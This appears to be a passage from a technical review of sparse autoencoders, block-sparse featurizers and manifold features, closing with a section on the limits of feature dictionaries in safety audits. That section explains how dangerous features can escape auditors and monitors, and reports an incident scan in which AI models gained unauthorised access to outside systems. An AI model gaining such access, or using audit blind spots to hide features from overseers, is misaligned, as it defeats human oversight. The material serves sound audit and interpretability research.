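If every feature is either on or off, the first atom assigned to a feature removes most of its loss and a second does not help. The best SAE with c atoms therefore gives one atom to each of the c most common features, so the number of features it recovers grows in proportion to the size of its dictionary.

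A manifold may keep benefiting from additional atoms. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of weights to reconstruct a circle, the loss continued to fall slightly as they added dozens of atoms, each firing on a shorter arc. To study the consequences, they number the features from most to least common and assume two power laws:

- the frequency pᵢ falls as i^−(1+α);
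- the loss L(n) falls as n^−β, with the same β for every feature.

At the best allocation, one more atom must reduce the total loss equally wherever it goes. The reduction for feature i is proportional to pᵢnᵢ^−(1+β), so nᵢ must be proportional to i^−γ, where

γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β > α, then γ < 1, so the shares fall slowly and the number of features found grows in proportion to c. If β < α, then γ > 1, and the shares i^−γ have a finite sum even over infinitely many features. The most common manifolds then occupy a fixed fraction of the dictionary however large it becomes, and the number of features with at least one atom grows only as c^(1/γ).

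With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for instance, the most common manifold takes up about a third of all atoms, and a dictionary ten times larger finds only about five times as many features. The reconstruction loss would keep falling along a smooth power law, so the loss curve alone would not reveal the problem.

A single manifold can use up most of an SAE's atoms. Michaud and colleagues simulated how an SAE allocates its atoms when only the most common feature is a manifold and all others are on or off, with α = 0.5. For β far below α, an SAE with 100 million atoms found only three million features, and the remaining 97 million atoms all went to the manifold.

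The numbers come from comparing how much one more atom reduces the loss when it is used for the manifold or for a rare feature. With β = 0.05, the hundred-millionth atom on the manifold reduces the loss by about 0.05 × (10⁸)^−1.05, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The three-millionth feature occurs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times as often as the manifold, so giving it an atom reduces the loss by roughly the same amount. An atom for any rarer feature would reduce the loss by less, so those features get none, which could matter to an audit looking for something rare.

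### Whether real autoencoders waste atoms on manifolds

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether trained SAEs are in this wasteful regime, because nobody knows the true α or β. To estimate α, they measured how often atoms fire in SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Ranked by frequency, the firing rates in two SAEs fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so these measurements would make α negative, between −0.43 and −0.26. Those values are outside the range the model allows and are not evidence of the wasteful regime. Atoms also may not correspond one to one with features, so both estimates of α are doubtful.

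They also estimate α from the rate at which language models improve with size, on the speculative assumption that this rate reflects feature frequencies. Published values give an α of 0.07 to 0.34.

To estimate β, they trained SAEs on artificial spheres. When every point had the same length, the loss for spheres of dimension six to eight fell with a β of roughly 0.05 and was still falling at 10,000 atoms. That β is below every positive estimate of α, which would put SAEs in the wasteful regime. But when the length varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension. The SAEs had apparently learned a basis with one positive and one negative atom for each direction, the same count that Dalili and Mahdavi found for TopK.

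Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument against the wasteful regime, since features in real models vary in strength. However, the training objective does not explain the plateau. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem shows that extra directions lower the best achievable loss at every length above a small minimum and never raise it, so tiling would still lower the loss of an SAE with ideal codes.

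The encoder's fixed threshold is a likely explanation. It lets an atom select a narrow arc only if the radius is fixed, so narrow tiles stop working when the feature's strength, and therefore the radius, varies. For example, an atom that fires within 20 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1 fires within 62 degrees at radius 2 and never fires at radius 0.5.

Michaud and colleagues found the plateau with ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, both of which use fixed thresholds. A TopK encoder without biases selects the same atoms when an activation doubles in length, so it could keep narrow tiles at every radius. The plateau may therefore not extend to TopK SAEs, at least when K is too small for a basis.

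The directions of trained atoms are a more direct test of fine tiling, which should produce atoms with very similar neighbours. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few atoms had such neighbours. Some of the SAEs had 10 to 100 atoms whose cosine with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, but in the one Michaud and colleagues inspected, every such neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens. Many of the living atoms responded to single digits or letters. In an SAE for the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of atoms had very similar neighbours, but these could simply be duplicates.

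This makes it unlikely that a large share of Gemma Scope's atoms finely tile circles or other curves. It is weaker evidence about surfaces with more dimensions, because their neighbouring atoms can be less similar even when there are many more of them. About 26 atoms on a ring are enough for neighbours to reach a cosine of 0.97, whereas 10,000 atoms spread over a sphere in eight dimensions would typically have neighbours at a cosine of only about 0.9.

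Dalili and Mahdavi looked for coarser redundancy by clustering the atoms of published SAEs. They divided the number of atoms in each cluster by the number of dimensions that held 80 per cent of the cluster's variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. This redundancy is noticeable, but far less than the thousands of atoms per manifold in the wasteful regime.

The allocation model also assumes that training makes the best use of the available atoms, but Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs did not achieve this. Doubling the TopK dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 atoms slightly reduced the variance explained, from 85.2 to 84.5 per cent at K = 64 and from 86.1 to 84.8 per cent at K = 128. An optimal larger dictionary could never do worse, since it could include the smaller one's atoms and leave the rest unused. At these sizes, an SAE may therefore lose as many features to imperfect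 training as to tiling.

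## Dictionary methods that recover subspaces and manifolds as units

One can group atoms before training instead of after, and switch each group on or off as a unit. *Structuring Sparsity*, a study led by researchers at Goodfire, calls autoencoders of this kind block-sparse featurizers.

### A penalty on active blocks

The study starts from the additive mixture of manifolds and assumes that each manifold lies in a b-dimensional subspace. An activation is x = Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² per coordinate. Each block of z is independently zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise its b entries are drawn uniformly from a ball of volume V.

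Adding up logarithms gives the most probable code. The noise contributes −‖x − Dz‖²/(2σ²), every inactive block contributes log(1 − p), and every active block contributes log(p/V). Switching on a block therefore costs the same amount whatever numbers it contains. After multiplication by −σ², the problem is to minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − p)V / p)

Under this penalty, an active circle costs λ once, whereas a penalty on active atoms would charge for both of its atoms.

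The derivation supports the form of the penalty better than its size, because the formula for λ compares a probability (for the inactive block) with a probability density (for the active one) and so depends on the units. With b = 3, measuring the same activations in units one-tenth the size multiplies V by 1,000. The prior also covers a whole ball, so the penalty doesn't favour a circle over a disc.

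### Three encoders

Minimising this penalty exactly would require a search over supports. The study instead trains three featurizers that compute a code in one pass:

- The vanilla version applies a learned linear encoder, keeps the k longest blocks and sets the rest to zero.
- The Grassmannian version requires the atoms in each block to be perpendicular unit vectors and uses the same atoms to encode, so zᵢ = γDᵢᵀx with a single learned scale γ. It then keeps the k longest blocks.
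- The group-lasso version shortens each block uᵢ of the linear encoder's output to max(0, 1 − tᵢ/‖uᵢ‖)uᵢ, where tᵢ is a learned threshold. Training also penalises the sum of the block lengths, and the number of active blocks can vary between inputs.

All three allow negative values, so two atoms can reach every point in their plane.

One pass cannot remove all interference. In the Grassmannian version with γ = 1, block i receives its own contribution plus the projections of all the other active contributions onto its subspace. If the subspaces have random orientations and every contribution has length 1, the expected squared error is about (k − 1)b/d. With 64 active blocks of three atoms in 4,096 dimensions, that is under 5 per cent of each contribution's squared length. But a feature with a tenth of the others' strength has a squared length of 0.01, so the expected squared error would be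 several times larger than the feature's own squared length.

### A test with known features

The researchers tested recovery on activations built from 128 features in 128 dimensions. Half of the features were line segments, and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. The span dimensions of all the features add up to about 237, more than the 128 available, so the features were in superposition, unlike the 48 shapes in Bhalla and colleagues' test. Each activation was a noiseless sum of four features.

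For each feature, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence. They then measured how much of the variance in the feature's true contribution that block reconstructed on its own.

| Method | Average R² per feature |
|---|---|
| Least squares on the true active subspaces | 0.99 |
| The three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Mixture of factor analysers, repaired | 0.88 |
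| SMixAE, repaired | 0.85 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 0.38 |

The first row is an oracle, meant as an upper bound. Without noise it should reach exactly 1, and the study does not explain why it falls 0.01 short.

The comparison with the SAE is somewhat uneven. The researchers scored the SAE on one to three atoms, matching the dimension of the feature's span, while the best vanilla featurizer had four atoms in every block. They also did not try to group the SAE's atoms after training.

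Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested grouped SAE atoms on a similar set of 128 features. The Grassmannian featurizer scored 0.77 and individual SAE atoms scored 0.36, but grouping the atoms by their firing statistics raised the SAE's score to 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE's score fell to 0.59, while the Grassmannian featurizer's stayed at 0.77. Blocks still had an advantage, but a smaller one than the first test suggests.

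It is unclear why their featurizer scored so far below 0.93. *Structuring Sparsity* reports the best configuration from a sweep, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why two other methods fail the test

SMixAE, which Francel proposed for language models, also uses multi-dimensional units. Its encoder applies a leaky rectifier, which shrinks negative values, and then compresses the result into many small groups of numbers called experts. It keeps the experts with the largest norms across a batch of inputs, so one input may get more experts than another. Removing the rectifier and choosing exactly k experts for every input raised the score from 0.71 to 0.85. The researchers attribute the lower score to the rectifier, which they say restricts each block to a cone, but they report only the combined effect of the two changes.

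Mixtures of factor analysers have a more basic problem with sums. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use them to divide activation space into regions, each with a centre μ_c and a few directions W_c along which its points vary. The model generates an activation by choosing one region and then a point in it:

x = μ_c + W_c z + noise

To reconstruct an activation, the model averages over the regions, weighting each by the probability that it produced the activation. These weights sum to one, so the model, like a dictionary of landmarks, averages two active features instead of adding them. A separate region for every combination of features would avoid this, but covering every choice of four features from 128 would take 10.7 million regions.

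The repair keeps the learned subspaces but discards the probabilities, so the result is no longer a mixture model. It selects the k subspaces that best fit an activation and estimates their contributions jointly by least squares. The score of 0.88 shows that the learned subspaces were mostly right.

The same distinction limits a theorem in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* by Lu, Zhu and colleagues. They prove that the global minima of their autoencoder recover certain data spread across a union of manifolds. Each point in a union lies on one manifold, so the theorem does not cover sums of points from several manifolds.

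### Features that split or share a block

Block-sparse featurizers can also split a feature across several blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten Grassmannian featurizers on the same artificial data and counted the blocks needed to reconstruct each feature with an R² above 0.8. Features needed one, two, or more than eight blocks. Every feature fitted in a single block in at least one run, but which features split varied from run to run.

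Changing the number of blocks from 256 to 128 or 512 did not stop the splitting. Allowing eight active blocks instead of four made every feature split. The two blocks that shared a feature usually ended up nearly perpendicular, each covering variation that the other missed. Jerpelea and Ananthram suspect that both blocks start to learn the same feature early in training and then specialise, but say they do not fully understand why.

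A different selection rule reduced the problem by going through the blocks from longest to shortest and skipping any that overlap too much with one already chosen. This raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 per cent.

The opposite error also occurred, with as many as three line features merged into one three-dimensional block. Merging is a natural result of giving every block the same size, because a block with spare dimensions can use them for other features to reduce the reconstruction error.

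### Choosing the block size

Reconstruction error cannot determine the block size b, since larger blocks almost always fit better. *Structuring Sparsity* therefore compares block sizes by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. This is the sum of the bits needed for the list of active blocks, the numbers inside them, the remaining error, and a share of the dictionary.

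Blocks shorten the first part, as they do in the width estimates for random dictionaries. Naming 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while naming 48 separate atoms out of 24,576 takes about 497.

The researchers applied this measure to DINOv3, an image model from Meta. They set the required accuracy by coarsening the model's activations until performance suffered. Image classification and segmentation needed about 80 per cent of the variance, and depth estimation about 90 per cent. At 80 per cent, the Grassmannian version had its shortest descriptions with block size b between 2 and 4, and the vanilla version with b between 1 and 3, where 1 means no grouping. The minima were shallow, so the researchers trust the general preference for small blocks more than any exact value.

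In their curves, the number of blocks and the number of active blocks stay fixed as b grows. The list of active blocks therefore has the same length at every b, and the SAE at b = 1 has fewer atoms and fewer active coefficients than the block codes. The measured saving therefore comes from a smaller remaining error, not from the shorter list in the example above.

They also measured how many dimensions a block uses when it has more than it needs, mainly by the stable rank, which is the total variance of the block's code divided by its variance along the strongest direction. The average stable rank across blocks levelled off between two and four, even when b was 16.

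Another measure, the effective rank, gives more weight to weak directions. For the vanilla and Grassmannian versions, it was about 60 to 66 per cent of b at b = 16, or roughly ten dimensions. A typical DINOv3 block thus had two to four strong dimensions and several weaker ones, which could be part of the feature, part of another feature or noise.

One fixed block size will not suit every feature in a network. Jerpelea and Ananthram mixed blocks of one, two and three dimensions on their artificial data, and every version failed. Under the usual rule, larger blocks had larger norms, so they were selected too readily, even for line features. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's dimension reversed the bias. A contribution of length 1 in a three-dimensional block then scores only 0.58, and any one-dimensional block within 55 degrees of it scores higher. A good assignment of features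 to block sizes would have lowered the loss, but training did not reach it.

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) instead reduces each group's effective size based on the data. It gives every group the same number of atoms and adds a nuclear norm penalty that shrinks the directions a group hardly needs. In a test with known features, groups that needed only one dimension had an effective rank of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it, which is still far too high. Groups for eight-dimensional features kept an effective rank of 7.9.

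### Quadratic latents

Bilinear autoencoders avoid a fixed block size by changing what a latent measures. An SAE latent depends on a single inner product wᵢ · x. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, a latent is a weighted sum of squared inner products. With perpendicular unit vectors u and v, for example,

z = (u · x)² + (v · x)²

is 1 everywhere on the unit circle in their plane, so one latent can detect the circle at every angle. A sphere needs three squares. The researchers limit the total number of nonzero weights across the dictionary, and training decides how many directions each latent gets.

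The price is that the autoencoder reconstructs the matrix xxᵀ, which contains all products of pairs of coordinates, instead of x itself. This matrix is the same for x and −x, so the sign is lost. An additive mixture also stops being additive, because

(m₁ + m₂)(m₁ + m₂)ᵀ = m₁m₁ᵀ + m₂m₂ᵀ + m₁m₂ᵀ + m₂m₁ᵀ

and the last two terms belong to neither feature alone. The latent for a circle gives no information about the angle either. To find it, one has to project the original activation onto u and v.

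In every layer of Qwen 3.5 tested, latents that combined several squares reconstructed the matrix better than latents with one square. Five dimensions captured most of these combined latents well. Removing the limit on nonzero weights improved reconstruction further, but most latents then used nearly all the available dimensions and were harder to interpret.

Individual latents also depended on the strength of the sparsity penalty. Between autoencoders that differed only in this setting, latents agreed by 15 to 50 per cent, although the overall structure they captured agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar. The method can therefore find a stable subspace but divide it into different features depending on the penalty.

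### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The clearest result for blocks comes from the image model InceptionV1. Curve-detecting neurons in its early layers each respond to a narrow range of orientations, and SAEs trained on those layers divide the orientations among many atoms. *Structuring Sparsity* found one Grassmannian block, with b = 16, that was active at every orientation.

As the researchers rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They split this loop into Fourier modes, where mode n completes n cycles per full turn. Modes 1, 2 and 3 accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance, or 89 per cent together.

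A Fourier analysis can assign variance to higher modes even when they contain only noise. As a check, the researchers passed a pure mode-1 signal with an equal amount of off-circle noise through the same block. Modes 2 and 3 each held about 0.04 per cent of the variance, so the original values reflect real structure in the network's response.

They do not show that the network uses the modes separately. The neurons' narrow tuning would by itself produce higher modes, because a response confined to a narrow range of angles is never a pure cosine.

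This block also shows that the stable rank can understate the dimension of a span. Each mode occupies a plane, so the first three need six dimensions. If the variance is split evenly within each plane, the strongest direction holds 29.5 per cent of the total, which gives a stable rank of only 3.4.

### Results on language models

*Structuring Sparsity* tests its featurizers on image models and suggests that block sparsity would probably suit language poorly. Dalili and Mahdavi report more encouraging results for language. They trained SASA on GPT-2 with 4,096 groups of six atoms, 20 of them active, and compared it with SAEs that had the same number of atoms and active values.

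One test measured absorption, in which the main latents for a feature do not activate on some inputs because other latents represent the feature there. For features marking the first letter of a word, complete absorption occurred in 8.7 per cent of cases with SASA and 21.4 per cent with the best SAE. Another test selected units that detect a family of concepts, such as weekdays, and used their values to predict which member was present. With at most six atoms per family, SASA reached 86.2 per cent accuracy and the best SAE reached 68.9 per cent.

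SASA reconstructed activations less well than the SAEs. On a scale where 100 per cent means that GPT-2 predicts text as well as with its original activations, SASA scored 98.7 per cent and the SAEs at least 99.6 per cent, so SASA lost about three times as much. Short descriptions of SASA's groups were also slightly worse at predicting the groups' activity.

Interventions on Mistral-7B showed that some groups affect the output. In prompts that called for a month, removing the component in the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86 to 41 per cent. Doing the same for control groups left it at 85 per cent or above.

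Larger groups can still combine concepts. One GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different parts of its six-dimensional space. The group could represent one broad feature for time or several separate features, and the low absorption score does not distinguish between these cases. The theory does not settle the question either, because Dalili and Mahdavi prove that SASA's training objective recovers a feature's subspace in one group only for activations with a single feature, and leave activations with several features to future work.

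Shafran and colleagues got good results with the method that scored worst on the artificial data. They trained mixtures of up to 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Moving an activation towards the centre of a region steered the models better than SAE features did in most settings, often scoring about twice as high. The mixtures also beat a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks that involved locating the part of an activation responsible for a behaviour.

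These tasks don't require a model to separate an activation into the features that sum to it, so the results don't contradict the synthetic test. But they show that the synthetic ranking poorly predicts usefulness on a real network. The artificial activations came from the same additive model that motivates block sparsity, with randomly oriented subspaces, features of equal average strength and no noise. A high score on them shows that a featurizer can recover such features if they exist, but not that a language model has them.

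Shafran and colleagues also found that broader concepts, such as emotions, were often spread over several neighbouring regions. Multi-dimensional units can therefore divide a large or strongly curved feature among themselves, much as SAE atoms do.

### From a subspace to a curve

Even a perfectly recovered block gives only the flat space that contains a feature. To see the feature's shape, *Structuring Sparsity* applies principal component analysis to the block's contributions. To steer the image generator SDXL, the paper also fits a flexible grid of points to the contributions in one block and moves along the grid, because other positions in the block might not correspond to a realistic image.

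The outcome depends on how one fits the shape. Seven separate weekday directions and a continuous weekday circle lie in the same plane, so both would give the same block. Fitting a smooth curve through the seven directions would add intermediate values that the network may never use.

The lower dimension counts for curved features also depend on this later step. A six-dimensional block could contain a curve with one free coordinate or a feature that fills all six dimensions. The featurizer does not distinguish between these cases, and its decoder accepts any point in the block. An investigator could use the lower count only after establishing the curve separately and restricting the decoder to it.

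## What a feature dictionary can and cannot certify in a safety audit

In a safety audit, investigators examine a model for dangerous knowledge, goals or behaviour. A feature dictionary can correctly describe every feature it contains and still lack the one they need. One well-tested example is enough to support a positive result, such as finding a feature that is active when the model deceives a user. A negative result is harder to support because it requires audit completeness, the claim that the audit would have found every feature of a stated kind in the model.

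### Finding nothing as evidence

Suppose auditors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain dangerous feature, and their method never gives false alarms. If the method detects 95 per cent of such features, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 0.6 per cent. If it detects 50 per cent, the chance falls only to 5.3 per cent, and if it detects 10 per cent, to 9.1 per cent. The strength of a negative result as evidence therefore depends on the detection rate, which auditors cannot learn from the search itself.

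Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the problem in a search of transcripts rather than features. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for the nonprofit evaluator METR, it discovered that the scan had missed a set of tests that had internet access and contained a fourth incident.

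Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is a useful check, but it shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the detection rate is above 47 per cent. This bound assumes that the four are typical of all incidents, but they all came from tests built by the same outside partner.

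### Features hidden by geometry

A collision can hide a feature without leaving any reconstruction error. Suppose a model has a feature for concealing income, and its direction lies halfway between two perpendicular directions, one for tax law and one for secrecy. At strength 1, it contributes 0.71 times the first direction plus 0.71 times the second. A dictionary with atoms for tax law and secrecy reconstructs this perfectly. The auditors see two familiar labels and no error to investigate. They cannot determine from this layer's activations alone whether the model has a third feature.

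Features that always occur together cause a similar problem, because training can merge them into one atom, as with dogs and animals. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists predicting when the SAE objective recovers the true directions despite such correlations, and when it merges them, as an open problem. In an audit, a merged atom is likely to get its label from its more obvious feature.

The stability theorems also guarantee little at current levels of reconstruction error. If a dictionary explains 85 per cent of the variance, the unexplained remainder has about 0.39 times the length of a typical activation, measured from the mean. If the true code leaves a remainder no longer than this, the earlier bound of 2ε/γ guarantees inclusion in the recovered code only for contributions longer than 0.77/γ. But when 64 perpendicular features of equal strength are active, each contribution has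 a length of only about 0.12, so the worst-case guarantee covers none of them, even with a perfect margin of 1. A random remainder would do much less harm, but features missing from the dictionary can line up with a particular atom every time they occur.

Auditors can also miss a curved feature that the dictionary splits among many atoms, because a single atom may suggest a false meaning, as Bhalla and colleagues warn. For example, a model might estimate a user's age, represent the estimate as a curve and use it to adjust its medical advice. Auditors who read one label at a time would see atoms for teenagers, middle age and retirement. Each label would look harmless, and none would show that the model is estimating the user's age.

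Fragmentation also weakens automatic filters and causal tests. If eight nearly parallel atoms share a contribution of length 1 equally, each has a value of about 0.13. A filter that keeps only the largest values may drop all eight, although the whole contribution would have ranked near the top. Deleting one atom leaves seven eighths of the contribution, so the model's output may hardly change. Similarly, Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with a single atom often works poorly because it pushes the activation off the curve.

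### Rare features and small shares of the variance

A sample of text may contain no example of a rare feature. If a feature occurs independently on a fraction f of tokens, the probability that it is absent from n tokens is about

e^(−fn)

Bhalla and colleagues trained their Llama SAEs on a sample of 500 million tokens. If a feature occurs once per billion tokens, a sample of that size has an e^(−0.5) chance, or about 61 per cent, of containing no example of it. The same feature would occur about 1,000 times over a trillion tokens of use. A sample needs about three billion tokens to have a 95 per cent chance of containing the feature at least once.

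A sample is more likely to miss a feature whose activations are clustered. If the feature has the same average frequency but always activates in runs of 100 consecutive tokens, the expected number of runs in the sample is 0.005, so the sample has a 99.5 per cent chance of missing it.

One example would rarely be enough to learn a feature. Michaud and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, as their allocation model predicts. Suppose, in that model, that every feature is on or off and needs one atom, that α = 0.5, and that the most common feature is active on one token in ten. The rarest feature in an ideal dictionary of 32,768 atoms then occurs about once per 59 million tokens. Reaching features that occur once per billion tokens takes about 216,000 atoms, and more if common manifolds use up some of them.

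Even if training produces an atom for the rare feature, auditors may discard it as dead. An atom that fires on average once per billion tokens has a 78 per cent chance of not firing for 250 million tokens, roughly the period that Michaud and colleagues used to identify dead atoms.

The reconstruction score is almost useless for detecting such omissions. A rare feature's share of the variance is roughly its frequency times the square of its strength, where strength is the length of its contribution relative to that of a typical activation. For example, a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 with strength 0.1 accounts for one millionth of the variance. Leaving it out lowers a score of 0.85 to 0.849999. If the scores of individual tokens have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average over a million tokens has a standard error of 0.0001, which is 100 times the change. The unexplained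 15 per cent of the variance could contain 150,000 features of this size.

The remainder on individual tokens is more informative. If the missing feature has strength 1 and is perpendicular to the rest of the remainder, the squared remainder rises from 0.15 to 1.15 whenever the feature is active. Auditors can find these tokens by sorting tokens by the size of their remainder. For a feature of strength 0.1, the squared remainder rises only from 0.15 to 0.16, which is easily mistaken for ordinary variation.

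*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that keeps this information separate. The method describes a model using features from a panel of reference models and reports any structure those features don't cover as a residual signal. A large residual indicates that the dictionary is incomplete, but a small one does not rule out the income-concealing feature above, because the dictionary reconstructs that feature with the wrong atoms and so leaves little residual.

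### Matching directions that never fire

Researchers often count a known feature as recovered if some atom points in nearly the same direction, but that atom can still stay inactive when the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) measured how often this happens in a small network with known features, each a single direction.

The network had 32 features and eight dimensions. It learned to represent 22 features and dropped the ten least important. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the atom with the largest absolute cosine. A cosine of at least 0.90 counted as recovery. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and recorded whether its matched atom fired. Bal also deleted the atom's value to see whether the feature's output fell, and set the value by hand to see whether the output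 rose.

With four active atoms, the SAE recovered all 22 features by the cosine test, but two of the matched atoms, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never fired for their features. With 13 active atoms, the SAE recovered 18 features, and three of the matched atoms never fired.

The abstract's much higher figure, up to 77 per cent, comes from an earlier run in which 17 of 22 matched atoms never fired. That count includes matches below the 0.90 threshold, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as above it. The better estimates for features that pass the recovery test are therefore 2 of 22 and 3 of 18.

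All five cases in the later run involved two features pointing in opposite directions. The absolute cosine ignores sign, so the same atom matched both features, but the encoder let it fire for only one. An auditor who monitored that atom for the other feature would never get an alarm. Yet setting the atom to a negative value raised the other feature's output by 143 to 310 times the average change in the remaining outputs. A successful steering test therefore does not show that an atom is suitable for monitoring.

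Other atoms in the SAE probably represented the silent features, so these results do not show that it lacked atoms for them. Each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs and has a mean squared value of one third when active, so leaving one feature of unit length unreconstructed would add about 0.017 to the error. The SAE with four active atoms had a total error of about 0.011 in the original runs. Matching by signed cosine might have found the atoms that represented the silent features.

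Bal also audited a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy, beekeeping and law. Each concept's direction was the difference between the average activations for eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Only seven concepts had an atom whose cosine with the concept's direction was at least 0.5, and one of those seven atoms never fired. With so few matches, this result is consistent with anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 58 per cent of such atoms never firing.

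The 76 concepts with no close match in the dictionary matter more for audit completeness. GPT-2 may still represent a concept such as beekeeping. The match could have failed because eight prompts give only a rough direction, or because the concept is spread over several atoms. One atom was the closest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal could not determine whether this came from the SAE, from a broad feature of the model or from the rough directions.

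### What later layers can read

A model probably cannot hide its features completely, because a feature affects the output only if later layers can respond to it. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the input affects the next-token prediction only through the activations at any given layer. Two inputs that produce identical activations at every position in that layer therefore produce identical next-token predictions. Later tokens may still differ, because the lower layers read the original text again.

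This makes collisions less dangerous. In the tax example, a component that reads only the current position must react the same way to the income-concealing feature and to the matching mixture of tax law and secrecy. If the feature triggers harmful behaviour, the mixture does too. Auditors could therefore discover the behaviour by steering with the two known atoms together, even if they never identified the income-concealing feature. But a dictionary of 32,768 atoms has about 537 million pairs, so they would need some reason to test this pair.

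Most components of later layers begin by applying a linear map to the activation. In the simplest cases, one direction is enough for both the model and the auditor. Levine describes work by Arditi and colleagues showing that, in several chat models, a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request. Adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off.

The model has an easier task than the auditor. A neuron needs to respond only to the features relevant to its function, and training has already set its weights to do this. The auditor has to find every feature of the stated kind without knowing where to look. The strict width requirements for linear readouts apply when every feature must be readable in every allowed combination, and a network can work well without meeting them.

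The model may also use far fewer features than a layer stores. Shi and colleagues discuss a result by Adler and Shavit for certain families of logical tasks. A network of fixed depth that can compute every task in a family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. This limits how many features later layers can compute from a crowded layer, but it does not show which features they use.

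The auditor's noise level does not apply to the model. If a missing feature has strength 0.1 and all other activity along its direction is typically about 0.02, a neuron that reads this direction receives a signal five times as large as the interference. The auditor's dictionary has no atom for the feature, so the auditor sees it only as a small part of a remainder of length 0.39.

Attention can further strengthen weak signals relative to noise by combining many positions. Averaging over 100 positions reduces independent noise tenfold and leaves a constant signal unchanged. A feature can therefore influence the output even if it is too weak to read reliably from any single activation.

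### Weights, other layers and interventions

Auditors can also examine a model's weights, which are the same whether or not a rare feature occurs in the sample. If a neuron responds to a feature that appears once per billion tokens, its input weights contain the direction it responds to. Examining weights could in principle solve the sampling problem, but weights are difficult to interpret. A neuron may respond to several features, and its weight vector does not indicate which ones actually occur.

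Shi and colleagues describe two families of methods that go beyond dictionaries of activations. One replaces part of the network with an interpretable approximation, such as a transcoder, which imitates the computation of a sublayer. The other divides the trained weights into components. Either can reveal how the network uses a feature, but a method that relies on sample inputs to decide which components matter can still miss rare ones.

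Auditing more layers helps most when the failures at each layer are independent. If an audit independently misses a feature at each of three layers with probability 0.3, it misses the feature at all three with probability 0.027. If the feature never occurs in the sampled text, the audit misses it at every layer, so sampling different text would help more than adding layers, which would make no difference.

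Like steering, activation patching tests whether the network uses what the auditors have found. Researchers replace part of an activation with its value from another input and measure the change in behaviour.

Auditors can also test whether a harmful behaviour depends on the remainder, the part of each activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. They replace each activation with its reconstruction and rerun the model on inputs that produce the behaviour. If the behaviour persists, the reconstruction contains enough information to produce it. If it disappears, something in the remainder may have been necessary, although the replacement could also have disrupted the model in other ways. Auditors don't need to label any features for this test, but they must already know inputs that trigger the behaviour.

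### A certificate with stated conditions

So far, no theorem or score supports the claim that a dictionary contains all of a language model's features. A narrower certificate could still be useful if it stated which features the audit would have found and how the auditors measured this. The following example is hypothetical.

| Condition | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature class | Circles whose radius varies by at most 20 per cent | Test with circles of this kind |
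| Minimum strength | 0.2 of a typical activation's length | Measure detection at several strengths |
| Minimum frequency | One token in 100,000, spread over many documents | Count examples in the training text |
| Co-occurrence | Each circle often appears without any given other feature | Vary which features occur together |
| Layer and inputs | Layer 19, English web text | Draw test activations from the same source |
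| Decoder | A fixed SAE with K = 64 and a fixed method of grouping atoms | Freeze both before the test |
| Margin | The lowest value in sampled pairs of supports | Report it as an upper limit on the true margin |
| Detection rate | At least 95 per cent | Find 59 planted circles out of 59 |

The main test is to plant known features and see whether the auditors find them. The organisers choose one property of the text to determine when each planted circle is active and another to determine its angle. They then add the circle's contribution to the stored activations of the real model and train a new dictionary on the modified activations. The auditors receive the results without knowing what was planted or how many circles there are. A discovery counts only if they identify the correct plane and predict the angle on new inputs. Some tests should contain no planted features, to measure false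 alarms.

Bhalla and colleagues' 48 artificial manifolds are a model for this kind of test, but their activations were entirely artificial. Adding known shapes to real activations would include the interference and unexplained remainder of a language model. The additions need not disturb the dictionary much, since a circle with strength 0.2, active on one token in 100,000, adds less than one millionth to the variance. At that rate, 500 million tokens still contain about 5,000 examples of the circle.

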